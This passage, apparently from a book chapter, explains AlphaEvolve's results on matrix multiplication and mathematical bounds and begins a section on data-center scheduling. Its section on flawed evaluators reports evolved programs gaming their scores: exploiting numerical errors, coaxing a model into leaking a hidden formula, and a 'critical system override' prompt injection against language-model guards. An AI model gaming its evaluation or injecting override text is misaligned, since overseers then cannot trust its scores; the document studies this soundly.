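| Product | Goes into | Value | Wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a11·b12 | c12 | 1 | yes |
| a11·b12 | c22 | 1 | no, `p7` cancels it |
| a11·b22 | c12 | −1 | no, `p2` cancels it |
| a11·b22 | c22 | −1 | no, `p5` cancels it |

The seven tables add up to exactly ⟨2,2,2⟩. A decomposition of a tensor is a set of rank-one tensors that add up to it, and the tensor's rank is the smallest number of terms in any decomposition. Each term is one multiplication, so the rank is also the smallest number of multiplications that any method of this kind can use.

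Researchers often call the number of terms in a decomposition its rank, but *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F₂* (2026) points out that this number may exceed the true rank of the tensor. A 48-term decomposition proves that the rank of ⟨4,4,4⟩ is at most 48, but fewer terms may be possible. Nobody knows the minimum even for two 3×3 matrices, where the best known method, from 1976, takes 23 multiplications.

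A short decomposition is hard to find but easy to check. *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (Perminov, 2026) states the conditions for a correct decomposition as a list of equations, one for each cell of the tensor. For 4×4 matrices there are 4,096 equations, which a computer can check exactly and almost instantly.

### How AlphaEvolve searched

One common way to look for a decomposition is numerical. A program fixes the number of terms, say 48, and fills their lists with random numbers, 2,304 in all for the 4×4 case. It then repeatedly adds up the terms, measures how far the sum is from the target tensor, and changes all the numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This technique is called gradient descent. The error often stops shrinking before it reaches zero, and even a tiny remaining error means the method is only approximate.

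Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a standard solver of this type, with a rule for the starting values, a measure of the error and an off-the-shelf optimizer. AlphaEvolve evolved the solver, so the language models never had to write down the 48 products themselves.

The evaluator scored each version of the solver by running it on several matrix sizes from several random starting points. For each size, it recorded the smallest number of terms the solver reached and the share of starting points that reached it. The number of terms falls only in whole steps, and rarely, so the share gave the search a way to detect smaller improvements. Before accepting a decomposition, the evaluator rounded every entry to the nearest integer or half-integer. If the rounded terms still add up to the tensor, the method is exact. The prompt for the language models included a request for solvers that produce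 numbers close to integers or half-integers.

Novikov and colleagues published one set of changes from this work, which took 15 mutations. The evolved solver starts from smaller values, adds random noise to the numbers and to their corrections, and penalizes numbers that are very large or far from an integer or half-integer. The penalty for being far from an integer or half-integer grows during the run, so the solver can try a wide range of values at first and settle on exact ones later. Most of these techniques are familiar in machine learning, but combining them and choosing their strengths would have taken a person a lot of trial and error.

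The 48 products use complex numbers, which have the form *x* + *yi*, where *i*² = −1. In the printed code, the line that sets the starting values already used complex numbers before AlphaEvolve changed it. At least in this example, the idea of searching among complex numbers came with the starting program, which suggests that it was a human contribution.

The evolved solvers beat the best known number of multiplications for 14 matrix sizes. These are five of the 14, and two sizes where AlphaEvolve only matched the record:

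| Matrices | Best before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4 by 4×4 | 49 | 48 |
| 4×4 by 4×8 | 98 | 96 |
| 3×4 by 4×7 | 66 | 63 |
| 4×5 by 5×6 | 93 | 90 |
| 2×4 by 4×5 | 33 | 32 |
| 3×3 by 3×3 | 23 | 23 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | 93 | 93 |

In the other nine sizes, the gain was one or two multiplications. At least one of the 14 results follows from another. A 4×8 matrix is two 4×4 matrices side by side, so the 96 in the second row follows directly from the 48 in the first. The old record of 49 dates from 1969, but the old record of 66 for 3×4 by 4×7 comes from a 2021 report by Alexey Smirnov, a specialist in such searches.

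Most of the results, including the 48-multiplication algorithm, came from a simple starting program. For some matrix sizes, Novikov and colleagues got better results after they added their own ideas to that program.

### What the saving is worth

A 1024×1024 matrix can be split into a 4×4 grid of blocks five times over. Using 48 products per round instead of 49 reduces the total from 49⁵ (about 282 million) multiplications to 48⁵ (about 255 million), or about 10% fewer. The schoolbook method takes about 1,074 million.

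AlphaEvolve's original count of 48 treats multiplying two complex numbers as one multiplication, but it takes at least three real multiplications. If the matrices contain only real numbers, as they usually do, the algorithm therefore needs at least 144 multiplications, more than twice the schoolbook method's 64. The comparison with 49 is only fair for matrices that already contain complex numbers.

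Dumas and colleagues removed this obstacle with a version that uses only fractions, but it needs many additions. Besides the 48 products, their shortest program takes 315 operations, mostly additions and some multiplications or divisions by powers of two. The comparable figure for two rounds of Strassen's formulas is 198. If every operation counts equally and the matrices are split down to single numbers, a 1024×1024 product takes about 2.75 billion operations with the new method, 1.97 billion with Strassen's formulas and 2.15 billion with the schoolbook method. The new method therefore uses 40% more operations than Strassen's, even though it makes 10% fewer multiplications.

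Programmers can avoid most of this by splitting the matrices only once and multiplying the blocks in the ordinary way. By the same operation counts, the new method then beats two rounds of Strassen's once the blocks have about 60 rows. But a single round can save at most one product in 49. For matrices with 4,000 rows, the saving is about 1.9%, and moving the extra intermediate results in and out of memory could easily cancel it.

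Dumas and colleagues call their version a first step toward showing that such algorithms are practical. They expect to shorten the program further, but someone still has to find an order of operations that uses memory efficiently. Rounding errors are another concern with fast methods, and their paper *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) addresses them. Google's reported speedups in matrix multiplication come from a separate AlphaEvolve project, which tuned the code that runs on the company's chips.

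Exponents lower than 2.792 were already known, even among methods for small matrices. In 2013, Smirnov published a method for multiplying a 3×3 matrix by a 3×6 matrix with 40 multiplications. Using it in all three orientations gives a method for 54×54 matrices with 40³, or 64,000, multiplications, and an exponent of about 2.774. The 48-multiplication algorithm is important mostly because it answered an old question about one matrix size.

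### Was it new?

Novikov and colleagues describe the result as the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm "in this setting" in 56 years. The qualification matters because people and machines had already got below 49 multiplications in other settings.

One of these was AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system published in *Nature* in 2022, which did not use a language model. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes how it turned the problem into a game. The position is a tensor, each move is one multiplication, and the player tries to reduce the tensor to zero in as few moves as possible. AlphaTensor learned to play by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves, an approach taken from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go.

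AlphaTensor found a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but only for the two-element field, which contains just 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. Adding and subtracting are the same there, so more terms cancel. Any method with whole-number coefficients also works in the two-element field, but a method for that field may not work outside it.

Researchers can sometimes use Hensel lifting to convert a two-element method into one that works with ordinary numbers. They adjust the coefficients so that the equations hold modulo 4, then modulo 8, then 16 and so on, until they can recover ordinary whole numbers or fractions. Perminov gives a 47-product method for 4×4 matrices as an example where this fails. Conversely, the 48-product method of Dumas and colleagues requires dividing by 2, which is impossible when 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaTensor's and AlphaEvolve's results therefore hold in different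 number systems, and neither improves on the other.

People had also beaten 49 for ordinary numbers, by letting the factors change places. A trick that Shmuel Winograd published in 1968 uses the identity

```
a1·b1 + a2·b2 = (a1 + b2)·(a2 + b1) − a1·a2 − b1·b2
```

On the right, `a1·a2` involves only the first matrix, so one can compute it once per row and reuse it. Likewise, one can compute `b1·b2` once per column of the second matrix. For 4×4 matrices, the 16 entries of the result take two products each, as do the four rows and the four columns. The total is 32 + 8 + 8 = 48 multiplications, the same as AlphaEvolve's. Abraham Waksman reduced the count to 46 in 1970.

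But expanding the right-hand side gives `b2·a2` where the left has `a2·b2`. These are equal for numbers but usually not for matrices, so the trick fails on blocks. The trick still works in the last round, when the entries are single numbers, but using it there does not lower the exponent. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications exist but cannot be applied recursively. Critics who cite these older methods are right that 48 was not a new low for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of numbers, but the older methods do not contradict the claim about recursive methods.

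A more serious challenge comes from a paper that Igor Kaporin published in November 2024, half a year before the AlphaEvolve white paper. He used nonlinear least squares, a conventional numerical technique, to look for complex-valued solutions of the decomposition equations. Dumas and colleagues write in a footnote that he had announced "a previous similar result". They also report that Yoav Moran, Oded Schwartz and Shuncheng Yuan compared the two decompositions in 2026 and found that no change of coordinates turns one into the other, and that Kaporin's requires complex numbers.

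If Kaporin's result is correct, AlphaEvolve was not the first to get below 49 multiplications in the complex numbers, and conventional software could do it too. AlphaEvolve would still have found a different algorithm that proved more useful, because mathematicians could rewrite it with fractions.

That rewriting took the insight that one can change the coordinates of the matrices without changing the result, because *AB* equals (*AV*)(*V*⁻¹*B*) for any invertible matrix *V*. Each change turns one multiplication method into another that uses the same number of multiplications. Even Strassen's method acquires complex numbers if one chooses the coordinates badly. Dumas and colleagues asked whether the complex numbers in AlphaEvolve's method were also unnecessary.

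Infinitely many coordinate changes are possible, but the method's symmetry made the search manageable. The 48 terms fall into a group of 16 and a group of 32, and applying certain symmetry operations to any term in a group produces all the others. The mathematicians therefore only had to find coordinates that removed the complex numbers from two terms and from four basic symmetry operations. They succeeded, and also removed the complex numbers from AlphaEvolve's 63-product method for multiplying 3×4 by 4×7 matrices.

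### Later records without language models

Other researchers continued to improve these numbers, mostly with a technique called the flip graph, which Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer introduced in 2023. It starts from a correct method, which can be the schoolbook one, and makes random changes that keep it correct. A typical change, or flip, takes two terms with the same first factor and rearranges the rest:

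```
a⊗b⊗c + a⊗b'⊗c'   becomes   a⊗(b + b')⊗c + a⊗b'⊗(c' − c)
```

Here ⊗ joins the three lists of a rank-one term. Both sides have the same sum, so the new method is still correct. After many flips, two terms may share two of their three factors. The program can then merge them, which saves a multiplication. If the search gets stuck, the program can add a term and continue. No step requires mathematical knowledge beyond these rules.

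Flip graphs were already competitive when AlphaEvolve appeared. In February 2025, a flip-graph search by Moosbauer and Michael Poole had set the record of 93 multiplications for 5×5 matrices, which AlphaEvolve only matched. In October, *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025) reported better bounds for about thirty sizes. A month later, *Fast Matrix Multiplication via Ternary Meta Flip Graphs* (2025) added records that use only −1, 0 and 1 as coefficients, which suit hardware because they require no extra multiplications.

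Perminov's June 2026 paper is the most extensive. It covers all 680 sizes with dimensions from 2 to 16 and improves the record for 207 of them. For example, the number of multiplications for 9×9 matrices fell from 498 to 486. Perminov used a laptop and a desktop computer, in runs lasting from several days to two weeks.

Only about a tenth of Perminov's improvements came directly from flip-graph search. Most came from a better way of combining small methods into large ones. One of his examples starts with a method for multiplying 2×3 by 3×4 matrices that uses 20 products, and applies it to matrices whose entries are 2×4 and 4×2 blocks. Each block product takes 14 multiplications, so computing them separately takes 20 × 14 = 280. But eight of the 20 products form four pairs with the same left factor. Multiplying one matrix by two others is the same as multiplying it by a single wider matrix,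 which takes 26 multiplications here instead of 28. The total drops to 4 × 26 + 12 × 14 = 272. Smith introduced this construction and Sedoglavic generalized it, and a random-walk search could then make use of it.

Perminov improved the records for 207 sizes, none of which is among AlphaEvolve's 14. This doesn't prove that all 14 records still stand, since another search could have lowered one earlier. When Dumas and colleagues revised their paper in July 2026, the lowest count they gave for 4×4 matrices was still 48 multiplications, except in arithmetic modulo 2.

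The flip-graph searches may have missed the 48-multiplication algorithm because of the number system they used. *Exploring Commutative Matrix Multiplication Schemes via Flip Graphs* (2025) explains that researchers usually run these searches in the two-element field, for simplicity and speed, and lift the results afterwards. The known version of the algorithm that uses only fractions involves division by 2, so it has no counterpart in that field for such a search to find.

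### What the case gives each reading

AlphaEvolve's result supports the science-first reading, because the system found a correct algorithm that specialists wanted even though its models could not do most of a mathematician's job. AlphaTensor is a stronger example, because it could do nothing except play its game. The discovery step in this area of mathematics clearly does not require general competence. But people had reduced the problem to decomposing a tensor decades earlier. People also chose the number system and did the work that made the result usable with ordinary numbers.

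The reading that credits easy checking fits this case best. Gradient descent, game playing, random flips and evolved programs have little in common as methods, but all have produced records in matrix multiplication, where a computer can confirm an answer exactly and with very little computation.

The evidence for the general-ability reading is mixed. Perminov made progress with two computers and no language model, and Kaporin may have reached 48 multiplications without one too. Still, AlphaTensor's designers built a system around this one problem, whereas Novikov and colleagues used a single system, AlphaEvolve, for matrix products, circle packings and data-center schedules. This fits the idea that with a language model, people don't have to design a new system for each problem.

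## Mathematical bounds: how many records fell and how much they matter

AlphaEvolve's developers and their collaborators tried the system on dozens of mathematical problems besides matrix multiplication. Most involve finding how large or small some quantity can be, and mathematicians had already set records for nearly all of them. Together, the attempts show how often program search beats such records and by how much, which a single famous success could not show.

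### How one example proves a bound

A difference basis is a set of marks on a ruler that can measure every whole-number length from 1 to *n*, each as the distance between two marks. For example, marks at 0, 1, 4 and 6 are enough for *n* = 6, because the distances between them are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. To compare rulers of different lengths, mathematicians square the number of marks and divide by *n*, which gives 16/6, or about 2.667, in this example. They want to know how low this ratio can go.

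Any ruler gives an upper bound on the smallest possible ratio. The previous record, a ruler with 128 marks that measures every length up to 6,166, gave a ratio of 2.6571. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve lowered this to 2.6390. Anyone can confirm the result by listing the distances between the marks, without knowing how the system found them.

A lower bound is a claim about all possible rulers, so no single ruler can prove one. Mathematicians have shown by a general argument that the ratio never falls below 2.434. Better rulers can only bring the upper bound closer to that figure.

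Program search therefore suits constructions better than proofs, because incomplete proofs are hard to score. In many of their problems, Georgiev and colleagues could use AlphaEvolve on only one of the two bounds, the one an example can improve.

### The records in the white paper

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on over 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%, or roughly ten problems. In many of the matched cases, the known construction is probably already the best possible. But the developers chose problems that suit the method, so the percentages do not describe mathematics in general.

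The gains vary a lot in size. One of the smallest is in the minimum overlap problem, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It starts with the numbers from 1 to 2*n*, divided into two groups of equal size. Subtracting every number in the second group from every number in the first gives a list of differences, and the aim is to choose the groups so that the most common difference occurs as few times as possible. With the numbers 1 to 4, the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4} give the difference −2 twice, while {1, 4} and {2, 3} give four different differences. For large *n*, the lowest achievable count is close to a fixed fraction of *n*, and AlphaEvolve lowered the upper bound on that fraction from 0.380927 to 0.380924.

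Another problem asks how many more differences than sums a pair of number sets can have. For sets *A* and *B*, let *A* + *B* be the set of all sums and *A* − *B* the set of all differences. Mathematicians look for the largest exponent *c* for which there are arbitrarily large sets with at most a constant times |*A*| sums but at least about |*A*|ᶜ differences, where |*A*| is the number of elements in *A*. A single suitable set *U* of non-negative whole numbers that includes 0 proves a lower bound:

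```
c ≥ 1 + log(|U − U| / |U + U|) / log(2·max(U) + 1)
```

The set {0, 1, 3} has six sums and seven differences, so the formula gives it a score of 1.079. The formula turns a question about infinitely many sets into a score for one set, so AlphaEvolve could search for sets with higher scores. The previous record was 1.1446. AlphaEvolve found a set of 2,003 numbers that scores 1.1479 and, after a longer run, a set of 54,265 numbers that scores 1.1584.

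The kissing number is the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. On a table, six coins fit around a seventh. In three dimensions the number is 12, which Isaac Newton and David Gregory discussed in 1694. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 balls, one more than the previous record. The evaluator added up how far each pair of balls overlapped, so AlphaEvolve could improve an arrangement gradually. Once the total was below about 10⁻²⁰, a mathematical argument could turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one.

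The table compares these gains with the proven bounds in the opposite direction. The last column gives the share of the remaining gap that AlphaEvolve closed.

| Quantity | Old record | AlphaEvolve | Bound from the other side | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum overlap | at most 0.380927 | at most 0.380924 | at least 0.379005 | 0.15% |
| Sums and differences | at least 1.1446 | at least 1.1584 | at most 1.3333 | 7% |
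| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | at least 592 | at least 593 | at most 868 | 0.4% |
| Difference bases | at most 2.6571 | at most 2.6390 | at least 2.434 | 8% |

These percentages are only a rough guide, because the true value could be anywhere in the gap. If the kissing number is 593, AlphaEvolve has already found the best arrangement, and the only remaining work is to prove that 594 balls do not fit.

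### Sixty-seven problems

In November 2025, Georgiev and colleagues published a much larger test, covering 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. They set out to report every problem they tried, including ones they attempted only briefly, so their paper is a better guide to the system's limits than a list of records.

One of the clearest successes was on a 64×64 grid, where the task is to choose as many points as possible so that no three form an isosceles triangle, counting three evenly spaced points on a line as one. Earlier researchers had found 110 points with PatternBoost, another AI-assisted search method. They suspected that 112 was possible because the best results for grids of side 16 and 32 were 28 and 56. Months of attempts to reach 112 had failed, but AlphaEvolve did so after a few days.

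In other cases AlphaEvolve mainly saved human effort. The ring loading problem, which comes from routing traffic in communication networks, is to find the smallest guarantee that holds for certain sequences of numbers. Martin Skutella had raised the lower bound from 1.01 to 1.1 after checking hundreds of millions of instances, in what he called "a cumbersome undertaking for both the author and his computer". AlphaEvolve raised it to 1.119, and preparing the search took people hours instead of weeks. Georgiev and colleagues say that a clever program written by a person would eventually have found the same construction.

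The moving sofa problem is to find the largest rigid object that can get around the corners of a corridor. For a three-dimensional version, AlphaEvolve also found a sofa with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the better of two earlier candidates. Researchers have studied this version far less than the classic two-dimensional one, where AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of the known optimum.

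Many of the unsuccessful runs looked for counterexamples to famous conjectures, such as Sidorenko's conjecture about patterns in graphs. AlphaEvolve found none, but the conjectures may simply be true. The runs that missed answers people already had are more informative:

- In the Erdős discrepancy problem, one writes a long sequence of +1s and −1s. Starting from the beginning and adding up every *d*-th term must never give a total above 2 or below −2, whatever *d* is. The longest such sequence has 1,160 terms, and AlphaEvolve reached 380.
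- Another question about sums and differences has a known construction from high-dimensional geometry that gives a bound of 1.2715. AlphaEvolve reached about 1.21 in a few hours.
- The best constant in the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, which compares a function with its averages, is about 1.5675. AlphaEvolve reached 1.508 unaided and about 1.533 with hints.

Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve does best when a smooth score allows steady improvement and sometimes struggles when it doesn't have one. The high-dimensional construction may be an example of the harder case, since a program that adjusts a list of whole numbers has no obvious series of small steps leading to it.

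Some of the matches may also reflect memory instead of search. For the Hausdorff–Young inequality, a classical result about Fourier transforms, AlphaEvolve proposed the correct bell-shaped function immediately or after one or two rounds. The researchers attribute this to the language model recognizing the formula. In a test on prime numbers, the researchers hid the problem and revealed only that the score was related to number theory. The evolved programs still used the Möbius function, a standard tool for studying primes. However, they proved a bound of only 0.938, while J. J. Sylvester had reached 0.9926 by the same method in the nineteenth century.

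### What expert advice changed

AlphaEvolve could not beat 2.6571 on the ruler problem by itself. It set the new record only after the researchers gave it correct code for Singer difference sets, a known family of efficient rulers. Before it found the 112-point grid, the researchers also told it, based on earlier solutions, that a good arrangement would probably be nearly symmetric, with axes that might not meet in the middle, and would have most of its points near the edge.

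Without guidance, AlphaEvolve's progress on the discrepancy problem slowed at 200 terms. The researchers then suggested sequences that are multiplicative or nearly so. In a multiplicative sequence, for example, the sign at position 15 is the product of the signs at positions 3 and 5. With this hint, the system reached 380 terms in the same time.

The most surprising case involves Nikodym sets, which are defined in a finite geometry whose coordinates come from a number system with *q* elements, so a plane has *q*² points. In a Nikodym set, every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set, and the goal is to make the set as small as possible. If *q* is the square of a prime, mathematicians can leave out about *q*^1.5 points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only on the order of *q* log *q*. For *q* = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, that is about 94,000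 points instead of about 1.03 million.

The researchers ran the experiment again and told AlphaEvolve that the smaller size was possible, but not how to achieve it. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of *q*^1.5 points, and eventually several that matched the known result. Perhaps the target led the model to discard an approach that could never have reached it. On an open problem, nobody can be certain that such a target is achievable.

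Georgiev and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem used it, and they credit the best results to the combination of human expertise and computing. This is based on four people's experience rather than a controlled comparison, but the paired runs support it. This evidence weakens the claim that the system supplied everything the discoveries required. However, the hints were short and general, and AlphaEvolve still had to find the 112 points.

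Advice could also hold the search back. In their first attempt at any problem, the researchers built their own set of transformations into the evaluator, which restricted AlphaEvolve and led to poor results. When they wanted general rules, it helped to show the system its best solutions for small sizes only. They think this encouraged more fundamental ideas.

### High scores from flawed evaluators

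That first attempt also produced an early case of evaluator exploitation, in which a candidate scores well because of a flaw in the evaluator. The mathematical problem concerned the overlap between a function and shifted copies of itself. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the necessary integrals numerically. Repeated runs ended with highly irregular functions that received impossibly high scores because the estimates were badly wrong. The researchers later avoided this by allowing only step functions with a fixed step size.

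A subtler flaw appeared in a problem about triangles in graphs. Mathematicians know the smallest share of possible triangles that a large graph can contain for any given share of possible links. To see whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover these minimums, the researchers asked it for 100 graphs and plotted each one's share of triangles against its share of links. The evaluator joined neighboring points with straight lines and gave higher scores for a smaller area underneath.

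But the true curve bulges upward in places, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below it, through combinations that no graph can have. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines took in as much of this impossible region as they could, and it scored better than the proven optimum. The researchers noticed the error because they knew the right answer; on an open problem, they could have mistaken the score for a discovery. They replaced the straight lines with a rule that never goes below the true curve, and the search then converged to the correct solution.

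Two more cases arose when the evolved programs could call language models. In a guessing game, a program had to identify a hidden mathematical function and could ask simple questions of a cheap model that had been given the function. The model was instructed not to reveal it, but certain wordings led it to repeat the formula. The best programs soon did little except trigger this leak quickly. Restricting the model to "yes" or "no" stopped the leak, though many of its answers were wrong.

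The other game was a logic puzzle with three guards and three doors that hid $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one is truthful only about the first door. Cheap language models played the guards. Within minutes AlphaEvolve found a pair of questions that should always win $110, but the models often misunderstood them, and average winnings were only $83.

Clearer wording raised the average to $94. Later programs used prompt injection, text that makes a language model ignore its instructions. The winning question was worded as a "critical system override" with an order for the guard to tell the truth, and it earned $110 every time. This program got the maximum score without solving the puzzle, beating the earlier program that had solved it.

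In all four cases, the evaluator relied on an approximation or on a language model's answers. A ruler has no such loophole, because the distances between its marks either include every length or do not. The researchers could also close some loopholes in advance, but only if someone thought of them first. In the search for touching cylinders, for example, they required the contacts to lie inside a fixed cube to rule out nearly parallel cylinders that relied on rounding errors.

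### Tables, networks and hard problems

Other groups have since applied the method to combinatorics, where exact checking is often easy. Ramsey numbers are a classic example. *R*(*r*, *s*) is the smallest number of people that guarantees either *r* people who all know each other or *s* people who are all strangers. If five people sit in a circle and each knows only their two neighbors, no three all know each other and no three are all strangers. This one example proves that *R*(3, 3) is at least 6, and a general argument shows that it is exactly 6.

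In 2026, Ansh Nagda, Prabhakar Raghavan and Abhradeep Thakurta used AlphaEvolve to raise lower bounds on Ramsey numbers. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) reports that they improved seven bounds. In that paper, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues adapted the scoring method to Zarankiewicz numbers, using the open-source system OpenEvolve.

Their problem concerns tables of zeros and ones. The Zarankiewicz number *Z*(*m*, *n*, 3, 3) is the largest number of ones that a table with *m* rows and *n* columns can contain without any three rows and three columns having ones in all nine places where they cross. For a 3×3 table the answer is 8. Mathematicians usually state the problem in terms of graphs (networks), but Bhan and colleagues chose tables because language models have trouble reasoning about graphs.

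Each evolved program produced two tables. The first had to satisfy the rule and earned points for its ones. Those points were doubled if the table matched the best one so far and quadrupled if it beat it. The second table could break the rule and scored higher the fewer violations it had for its number of ones, so near misses could also guide the search.

The search determined three numbers exactly: *Z*(11, 21, 3, 3) = 116, *Z*(11, 22, 3, 3) = 121 and *Z*(12, 22, 3, 3) = 132. Other mathematicians had already proved that those tables cannot hold more ones, so finding tables with that many was enough. Each table size cost about $15 to $30 to search, so this kind of result no longer requires a large laboratory.

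Bhan and colleagues also report lower bounds for 41 other sizes. As far as they know, nobody had published explicit values for these, so there was no record to beat. They suspect that many of their values are the best possible, but their search missed the optimum in three of the seven sizes they tested with known answers. This suggests that a good number of the 41 bounds could be improved.

Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta had earlier used AlphaEvolve in complexity theory, the study of how hard it is for computers to solve problems. Georgiev and colleagues mention new results on the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, and on MAX-k-CUT, which asks how to divide a network into *k* groups with as many links as possible between groups. Computer scientists do not expect any fast algorithm to solve these problems exactly. A hardness-of-approximation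 result shows that even getting within a certain percentage of the best answer is too hard.

Such a result is a claim about all fast algorithms, but its proof often depends on a gadget, a small structure that translates one problem into another. Under existing theory, a better gadget gives a stronger theorem. A search for examples can therefore help prove a general statement if people have already worked out how the statement follows from the example.

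### How long the records lasted

People with more specialized methods soon beat some of AlphaEvolve's records. After the white paper appeared, mathematicians raised the bound for sums and differences from 1.1584 to 1.173050 and then to 1.173077. They used ideas closer to the original hand-made constructions, and their two improvements together were slightly larger than AlphaEvolve's. AlphaEvolve's lower bound of 593 for the kissing number lasted longer and was still the best known in the table that Georgiev and colleagues printed.

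Another record fell several times. Two random numbers are drawn independently from the same distribution, and the problem is to find how closely the distribution of their sum can resemble a flat block, on a scale where 1 is a perfect block. AlphaEvolve raised the record from 0.8892 to 0.8962 in a quick experiment. Christopher Boyer and Zane Kun Li independently reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods. Georgiev and colleagues then ran AlphaEvolve for longer. It also arrived at gradient-based methods, combined them with other techniques and reached 0.961 with a function that has 50,000 steps.

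A related problem is to find how low the peak of such a sum's distribution can be if the original numbers all lie within an interval of length one half. AlphaEvolve lowered the upper bound from 1.5099 to 1.5032 after its users told it about an existing optimization method. Damek Davis tried a range of other methods but could not improve on AlphaEvolve's results, so this record, at least, was not easy to reach with a standard optimizer.

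A problem about factorials allows a fairer test because researchers later found the exact answers. The number *N*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *N*, and the task is to write it as a product of *N* factors with the smallest factor as large as possible. For 4! = 24, the best choice is 2 × 2 × 2 × 3. AlphaEvolve beat an existing program for 20 values of *N*. An exact method showed that AlphaEvolve had found the optimum for ten of these values and fallen short for the other ten, usually by one or two.

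Records for packing circles are less informative. Others improved AlphaEvolve's published packings in later decimal places, and a brief new run then beat those improvements. Georgiev and colleagues say further gains on these problems depend mostly on how much computing someone is willing to use, and *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* questions how much the evolutionary loop adds to them.

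### From a better example to a theory

A problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad shows the difference between finding an example and proving that it is the best. Contestants had to place rectangular tiles on a 2025×2025 grid so that each row and each column has exactly one uncovered square, using as few tiles as possible. An easy pattern takes 4,048 tiles, but 2,112 are enough. AlphaEvolve found optimal patterns for every grid whose side is a perfect square, as 2025 is. The harder part is proving that fewer tiles cannot work, which AlphaEvolve cannot currently do, according to Georgiev and colleagues.

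Other AI systems supplied proofs for some of its constructions. The best example concerns Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction and should again be as small as possible. In a three-dimensional finite geometry with *p*³ points, AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most

```
p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8
```

points. It works for every prime *p* that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. With *p* = 13, it needs at most 697 of the 2,197 points.

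AlphaEvolve had tested the construction on many primes, but such tests cannot prove that it works for all of them. Deep Think, a reasoning system from Google, derived the formula for the construction's size and wrote a proof. AlphaProof, another Google system, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Deep Think's proof for four dimensions involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand.

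The improvement was modest. The two largest terms of the formula were already known, and AlphaEvolve refined only the smaller remainder, which earlier work had not focused on. In four dimensions, its construction matched a published one except in a three-dimensional part of the space. The researchers had not given it that publication, and they considered the result a great example of finding deep number-theoretic structure, though the language model may have seen the earlier work in training.

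For mathematicians, an idea they can use elsewhere often matters more than a better bound. Work on at least three of the 67 problems produced such an idea. For example, AlphaEvolve's three-dimensional Nikodym sets used complicated surfaces that even Deep Think had difficulty analyzing. The researchers replaced them with simpler surfaces and a probabilistic argument, which gave a better construction that works in every dimension from three up. Terence Tao developed it into a separate paper.

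Tao wrote another paper after AlphaEvolve worked on the arithmetic Kakeya problem. The problem is to find how much information one combination of two random numbers can contain when several other combinations contain little. The system raised one lower bound from 1.612 to 1.668. More usefully, when the researchers ran it on hundreds of variants, the best distributions looked like bell curves. This suggested a formula for how the answer behaves across an infinite family of variants, which the researchers could prove with existing methods.

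In the third case, AlphaEvolve exposed a mistake. The problem relates the roots of a polynomial to the roots of its derivative, given that the polynomial's roots add up to zero. The researchers believed they knew which constants make a certain inequality true, and they asked AlphaEvolve for polynomials that would rule out all the others. It ruled out slightly fewer than they expected. When they examined its polynomials, they saw that they had not made full use of the condition that the roots add up to zero. One step of their reasoning is exact only if all the roots are equally far from zero, but an odd number of such real roots cannot add up to zero unless they are all zero. They proposed two corrected inequalities as conjectures, and the mathematician Tang later proved both with a new technique.

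In each of these cases, the system produced examples and people worked out what they had in common. AlphaEvolve's score measured only the examples. A conjecture is a claim that a pattern continues beyond the examples, a proof establishes that it does, and a theory explains why and also applies to other problems.

A good score can even suggest a false pattern. In one problem, the goal is to find sets of *N* numbers, in arithmetic that wraps around at a prime, that have both few distinct sums and few distinct products. The known constructions give about *N*^1.5. For primes near a billion, AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better, which looked like progress on the general law. Further analysis by Deep Think and the researchers indicated that the advantage came from the sets being relatively small and would disappear as they grew.

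Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had found, because working out the right combination of standard ideas would have taken too much time and effort. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need new, deep insights. All four worked on the project, so their praise is not independent, but this also makes their account of its limits more convincing.

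If they are right, the records show that mathematics contained a good deal of fairly standard unfinished work, and that a machine can now do some of it with little effort. This supports the view that AI can automate part of a science early, but it is little evidence about the part that requires new concepts. The researchers suggest that systems like AlphaEvolve could help distinguish these two kinds of work. Mathematicians could run the systems on large collections of problems and label the ones they fail on "AlphaEvolve-hard", which would help mathematicians decide what to work on themselves.

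## Data-center scheduling and chip code: do good scores carry over to use?

A scheduling rule, unlike a mathematical construction, has to work on future jobs, so its score on past jobs is only a prediction of how well it will perform. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve on four engineering problems at Google, and other groups have since tried similar systems on similar problems.

### Packing jobs onto machines

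A program called Borg assigns each computing job that arrives at Google's data centers to a machine. A job fits on a machine only if enough processors (CPUs) and memory are free. The task resembles packing boxes into containers, except that each job has to fit within two limits, and Borg has to place it without information about later jobs.

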